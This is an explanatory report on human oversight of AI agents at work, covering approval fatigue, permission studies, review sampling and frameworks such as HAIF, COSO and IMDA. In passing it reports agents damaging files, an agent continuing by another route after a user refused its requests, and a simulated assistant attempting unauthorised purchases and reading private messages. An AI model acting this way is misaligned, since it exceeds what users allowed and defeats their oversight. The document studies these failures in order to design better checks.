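The strong reviewer in the last column detects 70% of the AI's errors and checks as much as suits her best. Both she and the company gain from the AI. A worker who can't detect the errors has no reason to look for them. She does best by passing on the output unchecked, which gives her a payoff of 3.1 rather than 2.0, but the company's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9. The work gets worse as execution gets easier, even though the worker knows the AI's error rate exactly.

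A better AI system can make this problem worse. With these numbers, the weak reviewer works by hand until the AI succeeds 57% of the time and then starts to pass on its output, but the company is better off only above 72%. Agents can handle routine taxi claims reliably, so their success rate there is probably well above 72%. The danger is greater with a task like estimating how much of the employee records work is finished, where an agent may be mediocre but convincing.

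The switch can also be abrupt. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with how much she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small improvement in the AI, or a slightly busier month, could turn a careful worker into one who checks nothing. Huang and colleagues found that the jump becomes smoother if heavy delegation has increasing drawbacks, but the quality problem remains.

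To show how a company might estimate the model's terms, Huang and colleagues used data from one clinician who read the same 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts' diagnoses on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone matched them on 36.8%. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. The model implies that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. However, the clinician's results with and without AI differ by only two cases, and Huang and colleagues don't present this as a test of their theory. They leave workers' loss of skill over time for future work, but it could matter a great deal, since people who stop doing a task by hand may get worse at checking it.

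### How often people approve without looking

Workers can also check less than they intend to. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. A related problem arises when an agent asks for approval before every action, which can produce hundreds of requests in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

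Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that people fail to read the requests, because most are probably harmless. An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what appeared to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the system replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

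Anthropic was introducing an automatic check to replace most of these requests, so it stood to benefit from a poor result for human reviewers. The testers also weren't risking their own code. The decline during long sessions is harder to dismiss, although testers who got through more requests might have been less careful from the start.

Reviewers may catch more mistakes when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections presumably reflect taste rather than a mistake in the plan, but they suggest that people read the plans.

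Real accidents follow a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned off approvals or otherwise let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't reveal what would happen. For example, a request to run a file named "setup" looks routine, but the file can contain any code at all. (Some reports involved both problems.)

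*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing doesn't always stop the agent either. One participant refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the participant could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended boundary.

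Sending people fewer requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

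The people who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones, while those with standing rules blocked about 40%. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people approved a larger share of the unauthorised actions that still reached them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead in this group.

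Yan's study used no real money or accounts, and participants took about 11 minutes on average. Some of the unauthorised actions were helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them isn't always a mistake. Yan also extended recruitment for the group with standing rules, so not all of its members were randomly assigned. The result still supports prohibiting an action in the agent's grant of authority, rather than having the agent ask for approval, when the company already knows it would refuse, as it does for changes to the schedule's baseline.

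Even a careful reviewer can't judge some requests one at a time because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose a project manager may approve purchases of up to $1,000, and an agent asks her for $900 on each of three days. Each request is within her limit, but together they may be a single $2,700 purchase that needed someone else's approval. She can notice this only if the approval screen lists the earlier orders.

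### What people notice that software misses

Companies should leave checks for some errors to software. A fixed rule will find a duplicate claim number more reliably than a tired clerk. But software can only compare a claim with the records it has. A project manager may know that the engineer was in the office on the day of the supposed hotel stay, even if nobody recorded it.

*Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) provides the best evidence from project work on whether human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. At a digital agency, three agile teams of six each built the same web page for a client over three two-week work periods, called sprints. For one team, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the planning, and the people carried out the plan without discussing it. Another team planned without AI. In the hybrid team, the model drafted the task list, forecast and risk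 log, and the people then had to hold a session to identify risks and record their assumptions.

| | AI planned | People planned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.38 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Risks that materialised and were in the plan | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| The same, for risks specific to this client | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Share of work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Time to recover from a change by the client | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
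| Total cost | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

One missed risk caused most of the extra work. The AI had chosen a styling framework that conflicted with the component library the client required. The team that relied on the AI's plan discovered the conflict more than halfway through the task and spent 7.2 hours on repairs. The human planners had suspected it and spent 1.5 hours checking for it in advance. Overall, the hybrid team cost $43 more than the team with the AI's plan.

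The study had one team for each method, so a single experienced developer could account for much of the difference. The researchers also designed the hybrid method after seeing how the other two teams had done, which gave it an advantage. The percentages in the risk rows are based on different numbers of materialised risks, 11 for the first team, 14 for the second and 15 for the third. The study didn't include the arrangement that many companies would probably use, in which a manager glances at the AI's plan and signs it.

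People also caught risks that the model missed, including an expiring login token and a font that was unavailable on the delivery network. These risks depended on the client's own systems, which gave people more reason to think of them. A newer model with access to those systems might find more of them, but it would still have no information about a problem that someone had only mentioned over lunch.

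The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that AI models tend to favour work produced by AI, which is a further drawback of leaving review to another model. None of the models that reviewed the unauthorised advertising offer in CoworkerBench objected to it. A person may be worse than these models at reading receipts but still be the only reviewer to ask the sales manager whether she agreed to the offer.

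### Designing a review that works

The easiest improvement is to ask people less often and show them more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do this. A company can let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can't harm anything outside. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%, but it protects the company only if someone has set the boundary correctly. A reviewer can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, or software can interrupt the reviewer only for risky actions. The paper describes this last option as the most promising for reducing fatigue and improving security, but found that no commercial product had adopted it.

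Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who already divides his attention this way. He lets an automatic check handle all his coding but reviews by hand what the agent writes on other people's work. The schedule agent's grant of authority similarly separates reminders from instructions to contractors. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. The screen should show the consequence in ordinary words, such as "send six people to 40 Mill Road on Tuesday", and not just a site code.

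**Sampling.** Suppose the expense agent approves 1,000 claims a month, ten of them wrongly, and a clerk has ten hours to review them. The catch rates below are assumptions, but they show what is at stake:

| How the clerk spends ten hours | Time per claim | Wrong claims she sees | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims | 36 seconds | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 claims at random | 6 minutes | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
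| The 100 riskiest claims | 6 minutes | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |

Random sampling catches the fewest errors here, although companies often recommend it. It is useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong, including on kinds of claims that nobody considered risky. A sensible clerk might review 80 risky claims and 20 random ones. The results from the random group should then change what counts as risky.

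A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding false claims to the queue. The errors reviewers find in real claims aren't enough to calculate it, because the company doesn't know how many they missed. Airports do something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The false claims should resemble the agent's past mistakes, since obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are. The payment system must also block payment of any planted claim that a reviewer approves.

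Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a clerk catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A company should therefore combine results over several months and not discipline someone for a bad week. It should also tell reviewers that it plants errors, without revealing which claims are false. Knowing about the planted errors might make reviewers more attentive, though none of the studies above tested this.

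Huang and colleagues extended their model to a worker with limited time or attention. When the limit is tight, the worker can't check thoroughly and delegates with less checking or none. A company that wants review should therefore schedule it as work, with a limit on the number of cases per hour, and not expect a project manager to fit it between meetings. In another version of the model, the company rewards visible checking, and fewer workers pass on bad output. The company would need to reward something meaningful, such as finding a planted error, rather than the number of minutes a document stays open, which workers can increase without checking anything.

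Watching reviewers more closely can backfire. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who knew that an HR specialist would see how much they relied on AI recommendations did so 14% less than other workers, and performed worse at a categorisation task. They apparently feared looking dependent on the AI. A company that counts only how often managers overrule an agent could get the same result, with managers rejecting good proposals to seem diligent. Scoring both wrong approvals and wrong rejections would be better, just as the F1 measure accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

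Reviewers can easily answer "Do you approve?" without thinking, so the approval screen could include a more specific question. Caraeni and colleagues required their hybrid team to look for risks that the AI had not listed, so the team could not simply agree with it. For an unusual hotel claim, the project manager could have to enter why the engineer needed to travel that week, and the system could compare her answer with the agent's. If she doesn't know, someone else should approve the claim.

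## What oversight structures have been proposed for organisations?

A well-designed approval screen helps little if nobody has decided which claims should reach it or given the clerk time to read them. Professional bodies, governments and researchers have proposed wider structures that set out who answers for an agent, which actions need a person's approval, what the company records and who can stop the agent. Almost all of these structures keep accountability with people. They differ more on how much an agent may do before a person checks its work, and very few are supported by evidence from a working organisation.

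### The Project Management Institute's AI standard

PMI's *The Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Portfolio, Program and Project Management* (2026) is the closest thing project managers have to official guidance on oversight. It covers both using AI to run projects and managing projects that build or introduce AI. Its eight principles concern the strategic value of AI, its risks, compliance and governance, staff readiness and culture, professional ethics, stakeholder involvement, continuous improvement, and data quality.

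The standard also divides practice into five performance domains. The table uses the names given by Pirozzi (2026), a contributor to the standard, in *On the First Global Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Project Management*. The questions are examples for the expense agent.

| Performance domain | A question it might raise |
|---|---|
| Managing stakeholder expectations about AI | Do employees know that software may reject their claims? |
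| Defining the scope for AI | Which claims may the agent decide? |
| Designing AI architecture with quality and reliability | Can the agent see hotel cancellations? |
| Executing strategic AI goals | Does it save as much of the clerks' time as the company expected? |
| Managing AI risks and uncertainties | Who takes a claim that the agent can't interpret? |

In *The New AI Standard*, written for PMI, Walch (2026) writes that AI can inform decisions but people remain accountable for the consequences. She wants teams to define where human judgement is mandatory, set escalation paths for uncertain outputs, and decide in advance how they will monitor the system.

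PMI describes practices for reviewing outputs and choosing when to accept or override a recommendation. This language fits advisory agents better than agents that act. A project manager can override a recommendation to approve a $480 hotel claim, but if the claim is approved automatically and the payment system pays it overnight, it is too late for her to override the decision.

The standard covers some automation. Pirozzi describes a continuum that runs from automating routine tasks, through assistance, to augmenting what people can do. But the continuum doesn't measure how much authority the software has. Software that formats meeting minutes and software that pays taxi claims both automate routine tasks, though only the second can spend money.

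PMI (2026) promised human-in-the-loop oversight "at every stage" when it announced the standard. This more likely refers to the standard's seven stages of an AI system's life, from initiation and planning to end-of-life, than to approval of every action. An agent that needed approval for every action could not pass even a taxi claim alone. The end-of-life stage is useful for projects because an agent can keep running after its team disbands. A company that adopts the standard still has to set its own spending limits and decide who can suspend the agent.

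The standard's authority comes from agreement among practitioners. The American National Standards Institute approved it, but that approval concerns the process used to write the standard and is not evidence that the standard improves projects.

### HAIF: a register, four tiers and time to check

The Human–AI Integration Framework (HAIF; Bara, 2026) applies much more directly to a team's daily work. It requires a named human owner for every AI output that enters a deliverable, crosses a team boundary or informs a decision. The team keeps a register of what it has delegated, at which tier, why and with what results. It also records error rates, review times and how often reviewers accepted bad work.

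The team chooses a tier by rating the task's structure, how easily someone can verify the result, the consequence of an error, and the AI system's record on that type of task.

| Tier | What the AI system does | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Helps a person do the work | Everything, as part of doing it |
| 2. Supervised | Produces the output | All of it, before use |
| 3. Monitored | Produces output that goes into use | A sample afterwards, starting at 20% |
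| 4. Bounded | Works alone within set limits | Exceptions, plus periodic audits |

To reach Tier 4, an agent must complete at least three work cycles at Tier 1, five at Tier 2 and eight at Tier 3, with few errors and no critical ones. This takes at least 32 weeks for a team that works in two-week sprints. An agent moves down immediately after a critical error, and any team member can trigger the move without formal approval. Bara made promotion slow and demotion fast to counter the pressure on teams to delegate more than they can check.

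The project plan includes time for checking. At Tier 2, Bara expects validation to take 30% to 60% of a task's effort and writing the specification another 15% to 30%. If the team can't staff the checks, it must change the plan rather than drop them. An item doesn't count as done until someone has validated it at the level its tier requires, which would help keep unchecked AI work from counting as earned value.

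Bara illustrates the method with an invented scenario about a six-person software team and offers no field test. A reviewer rejects a piece of code that passes its tests but breaks a business rule, and the sample misses a faulty test. The scenario also exposes a weakness in the method, as the team puts a documentation task at Tier 2 although the closest row of the decision table gives Tier 1, and the draft then needs heavy revision. The table also has no row for some combinations, such as a well-structured, easily checked task on which the AI system has only an emerging record.

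The table has a worse problem with tasks where errors have serious consequences. It forbids using an AI system that has no record on such a task, but a system can only build a record by doing the task, so if the table is taken literally, the system could never start.

HAIF also does not cover agents that delegate to other agents. Bara expects each agent in a chain to need its own tier and a human supervisor, but has not worked out how this would operate.

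### The Human Responsibility Core

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes that small and medium-sized companies first run an agent in "shadow mode", in which it processes cases alongside the existing staff but its decisions have no outside effect. An expense agent could build a track record this way without making any payments.

Koch and Wellbrock's central principle, the Human Responsibility Core, lets agents carry out tasks but leaves eight things with people: setting goals, judging context, judging values, approving, handling exceptions, managing relationships, bearing liability and improving the process. They would eventually let an agent complete standard cases alone, so "approving" is best read as approving the rules for those cases and deciding the exceptions.

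An organisation that expects someone to review an agent's output must give that person time, criteria, access to the evidence, training, and authority to reject or correct it. Otherwise, Koch and Wellbrock write, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless", which describes a moral crumple zone. A clerk with 36 seconds for each claim doesn't have enough time, and even a senior project manager lacks access to the evidence if she can't open the hotel booking.

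Each agent would have an entry in a register, an audit trail, a kill switch and a one-page charter stating the agent's purpose, owner, permitted and forbidden actions, and shutdown procedure. A business owner would be accountable for the quality of the work, a security owner for permissions, and an IT or security owner for incidents. Management would be accountable for any decision to expand the agent's use.

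One of their examples is an agent that closely resembles the expense agent. It compares an invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, then prepares a proposal to approve or book the invoice. It can't release payments above a threshold or change supplier records, and finance staff remain accountable for payment.

Koch and Wellbrock also propose a score for choosing which processes to automate. A team rates nine features from 1 to 5 and adds them up, after reversing the rating for risk:

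S = F + T + St + D + A + V + (6 − R) + E + B

The letters stand for frequency, manual time, standardisability, data availability, system access, verifiability, risk, employee acceptance and business value. A total of 38 or more marks a strong candidate for a pilot. But a process with the highest possible risk, and a 5 on everything else, scores:

(8 × 5) + (6 − 5) = 41

Because the ratings are added together, a convenient starting point can score well even if it is dangerous. Koch and Wellbrock separately list unsuitable starting points, such as high-value payments and decisions about employment, and a company should apply that list before it calculates any score. They present the framework as conceptual and still in need of validation.

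### Government and internal-control guidance

Official guidance on agents has multiplied in 2026, but most of it is not legally binding. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from IMDA, the Singapore agency responsible for the digital sector. The current version, 1.5, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA wants organisations to divide responsibilities clearly among their own staff and outside vendors, have a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and keep logs that make every action attributable. It accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale, so it also recommends auditing the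 overseers, partly by tracking how often they override an agent and how quickly they respond.

National cyber agencies are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for high stakes they also want a person's approval.

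Under the same guidance, systems should refuse access to any agent missing from a trusted register. Agents should have no write access to logs, and any request to delete a log should need a person's approval. Operators need a way to interrupt an agent during a task, and software should restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.

Taken literally, the advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks might rule out the expense agent, since claims can contain bank details and records of people's movements. The agencies support their advice with hypothetical scenarios and security experience, not a trial. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in August after an incident involving an AI agent.

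Other public bodies have concentrated on ownership. The New South Wales government's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (Digital NSW, 2025) makes the agent owner responsible for defining what the agent may do, what needs approval and what only people may do. The owner must also lock those limits so that the agent can't change them.

NIST's guidance is more general. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, NIST advises organisations to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI, and a later profile extends the framework to generative AI. Bara objects that frameworks this general can require human oversight without specifying who performs it, how long it takes or what the reviewer checks. NIST's work on agents has dealt mostly with identity and permissions, which help a company enforce an oversight structure but don't determine which structure it should use.

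The guidance closest to an expense agent's work comes from COSO, a group of five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's 2013 framework covers internal control, the procedures that keep a company's operations and accounts reliable. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to AI. Under this guidance, each AI tool needs a named owner who is accountable for the outcome and has the authority to change the tool. A committee from legal, compliance, IT, risk and operations approves high-impact uses and reviews new risks. The company also keeps an inventory of AI uses and periodically searches for tools that staff have adopted without permission.

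COSO proposes separating the people who configure an agent from those who approve its output. In one example, an agent that reconciles accounts may post a match by itself only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. More than one person must approve a change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results.

COSO bases the evidence a company must keep on how much the company relies on the AI. If a manager approves postings after looking only at the agent's output, COSO treats this as reliance, and the company must keep the prompt, settings, model version and reasons for its sampling. The requirements can be lighter if a person repeats the check on at least a sample and documents the result. The distinction is sensible because a manager who only signs the agent's summary adds no new evidence about the receipt.

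### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who is accountable | What needs approval | What is recorded | Who can stop or restrict the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | People, for decisions that AI informs | Points where the team has mandated human judgement | Monitoring and audits | People can override recommendations | Practitioner consensus |
| Bara | A named owner of each output | All output at Tier 2, less above it | Tiers, reasons, errors, review time | Any team member can lower the tier | Invented scenario |
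| Koch and Wellbrock | Business, IT, security and management, by activity | Exceptions and risky actions, and standard cases at first | Register, charter, audit trail | The incident owner, through a kill switch | Conceptual argument |
| IMDA | People in the organisation, with vendors' duties defined | High-stakes or irreversible actions | Attributable actions and decisions | A supervising person, in some arrangements | Company case studies |
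| Australian Signals Directorate | Whoever company policy names | High-impact actions | Actions, tool use, changes of permission | Operators, and software automatically | Hypothetical scenarios |
| COSO | A named owner of each tool | Low-confidence cases and changes of settings | Prompts, versions, outputs, overrides | The owner, with preset triggers for rollback | Short cases, no companies named |

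### Two proposals applied to the expense agent

HAIF and COSO's guidance both require a named owner, planned checks and records, but they would run the same expense agent quite differently.

| Situation | Under HAIF | Under COSO's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first month | A person decides each claim with the agent's help | The agent may approve claims above a tested confidence threshold |
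| An uncertain $480 hotel claim, after a good record at Tier 3 | The agent may approve it, and a person sees it only if the sample includes it | A person reviews it before payment |
| A confident misreading of the lunch policy | A 20% sample will probably reveal it | The threshold lets it through until a periodic check |
| A clerk notices a critical error | She can lower the tier at once | A change to the threshold needs several approvers |
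| The vendor releases a new model | The team reconsiders the tier if performance drifts | Staff test the update before it goes live |

The first two rows follow from what each method measures. HAIF assigns a tier to a type of task, so after a long run of correct hotel claims, the agent has more freedom with the next one. COSO's threshold applies to each individual claim. This seems better for the cancelled hotel stay, if the agent recognises that the booking and receipt disagree. If it misses the conflict, it may be as confident as usual, and COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong.

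Random sampling is better at finding confident mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly approves $60 lunches, as in the earlier example, and a clerk sees 20% of them and notices half of the errors she sees. Each bad claim then has a 10% chance of discovery. After 30 such claims, the chance that she has noticed at least one is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

By then the company has lost $1,800, compared with $30,000 after 500 claims. As before, this assumes that the clerk has not also misread the policy. COSO also recommends sampling some reconciliations and repeating them by hand, but lets the company choose the rate.

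People could disagree about HAIF's ratings. Bara describes a low consequence as internal and correctable, and a high one as legal, financial, safety-related or reputational. A wrongly approved hotel claim fits both descriptions because it is internal and correctable but also financial. If the agent has an established record and the claim is easy to verify, a low rating puts the claim at Tier 3, while a high rating puts it at Tier 2, which requires someone to review it before the company pays.

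The proposals' answers to the clerk's discovery can be combined. One person should be able to tighten an agent's limits immediately, but two should have to approve loosening them. Tightening the limits after a false alarm creates some extra reviewing for the company, but waiting for a second approver to return from holiday could let an error do much more harm.

### Cost and delay

The meetings that HAIF requires take little time. Bara's scenario adds 30 minutes of planning and a 15-minute review to each two-week sprint, which for six people comes to 4.5 hours out of roughly 480, or about 1%. The checking costs more than the meetings. With 1,000 expense claims a month, a 20% sample means 200 reviews, which cost $800 at the earlier figure of $4 each. If ten claims are wrong and average $200, the sample will contain about two of them, and a clerk who notices half of the errors will save the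 company $200.

Sampling at that rate is mainly useful for measuring the agent's error rate and finding repeated mistakes. It seems to cost more than it would recover from isolated mistakes alone. Bara lets teams sample less once errors are stable, and a 5% sample would cost $200 a month.

Organisations may also need checks before they can use an agent at all. Koch and Wellbrock cite research by Apostolou and colleagues in which companies built capable agents but did not put them into production because they had no way to verify the output. Sometimes the easiest solution is to remove the task. The cyber agencies suggest reducing or eliminating low-value processes before automating. For instance, a company that paid a fixed daily meal allowance would not need to check lunch receipts.

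The objection that approvals are slow is strongest when every action has to wait for a person, which most of the proposals avoid. Where approval is necessary, the agent can prepare the case by giving the reviewer the receipt, the booking and a marked discrepancy. The agencies also advise designing agents to keep working in part when something fails. Similarly, an expense agent could continue processing taxi claims while a hotel claim waits for approval.

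COSO suggests tracking how long exceptions stay in the queue, which would show whether approvals have become a bottleneck. Very fast responses are also a warning sign, since a reviewer who clears 50 claims in two minutes hasn't read them. Committees could cause the worst delays, so they should approve new kinds of use and leave individual claims and emergency stops to people who are available that day.

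### Too many agents, and agents that supervise agents

McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* argues that one manager with a small human team could orchestrate hundreds of agents. McKinsey, which advises companies on organisational design, gives examples of faster work and higher revenue but doesn't show that anyone can supervise that many agents. A manager with ten hours a week to supervise 300 agents would have two minutes a week for each.

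A register of agents helps to control their number, particularly if unregistered agents are denied all access, as the cyber agencies recommend. Without that restriction, the register lists only the agents that people remembered to report. It would be better to limit the number of consequential decisions each owner has to oversee than the number of agents per manager, because 100 agents that read schedules may need less attention than one that pays suppliers. A new agent would then be refused when its proposed owner has no time left.

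Another reply is to let AI systems do much of the supervising. The cyber agencies suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models. Suppose a supervising agent flags 70% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones. Among 1,000 claims with ten errors, it would flag:

(0.70 × 10) + (0.05 × 990) = 56.5 claims

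A clerk could review the flagged claims in under six hours and, if she notices half of the errors, catch three or four. That is much more efficient than reviewing a random sample. But about seven of every eight flagged claims would be correct, so she might start clearing the alerts without reading them.

A supervising agent can make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. COSO wants people to monitor the monitoring system by testing its accuracy on past cases and requiring two people to approve changes to its rules. Companies still need people to check a random sample of the claims that no agent flagged, because this is the main way to discover what the supervising agent misses. The supervising agent also needs its own human owner, because otherwise the company has only moved the accountability problem from the agents to their supervisor.

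### Owners in name only

Any of these structures can fail if the owner is just a name in a register. Bara argues that a person must be accountable, because nobody has enough incentive to maintain the checks when accountability rests with a process. But at HAIF's higher tiers, the owner may only confirm that the monitoring worked, while still accepting accountability for outputs they have never seen. Naming an owner doesn't guarantee attention either, as the managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues missed most of the planted errors.

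The proposals attach powers to the role. COSO wants owners to have authority to make changes, and Koch and Wellbrock list what a reviewer needs. Advice published by New Business, a British business site, adds that the people responsible should have an incentive to intervene. A finance manager whose bonus depends on fast reimbursement, for example, has a reason to leave a questionable agent running.

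A company can test whether an agent's owner has real control over it. Koch and Wellbrock's 90-day plan includes trying the kill switch during a supervised production test. IMDA's advice on the open-source agent OpenClaw recommends attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work. The finance manager could do something similar by suspending the expense agent during normal operations and timing how long approvals take to stop. If she has to open a support ticket and wait two days, she doesn't have real control.

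### What has been tried at work

The clearest example from a named organisation is in IMDA's framework. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation, replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent. It first scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The scores produced three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
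|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Propose a solution and act when the employee who asked confirms it |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and act only after an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

For each first-tier request, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year.

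This shows that a company can run such a structure, but gives little evidence of how well it prevents mistakes. The case study includes no error rate, no count of bad approvals and no comparison with the previous arrangement. Dayos built the agent on a platform that it sells, so it has a commercial interest in a good result. It may have designed the tiers independently of Singapore's framework, which would make this an example of the approach and not a test of it.

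COSO's cases are harder to assess because they name no companies. In one, a legal team's software became worse at reading scanned contracts after a vendor's update. The team found the problem through quarterly monitoring and reversed the update within 24 hours. This is a plausible account of how monitoring should work, but outsiders can't check it. HAIF and the Human Responsibility Core have no reported trial in a working organisation.

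Dayos's first tier also wouldn't transfer directly to expenses. An employee's confirmation of a password reset is a useful check because she wants the password to work, but if she confirms the approval of her own hotel claim, she gets $480 whether or not the claim is valid.
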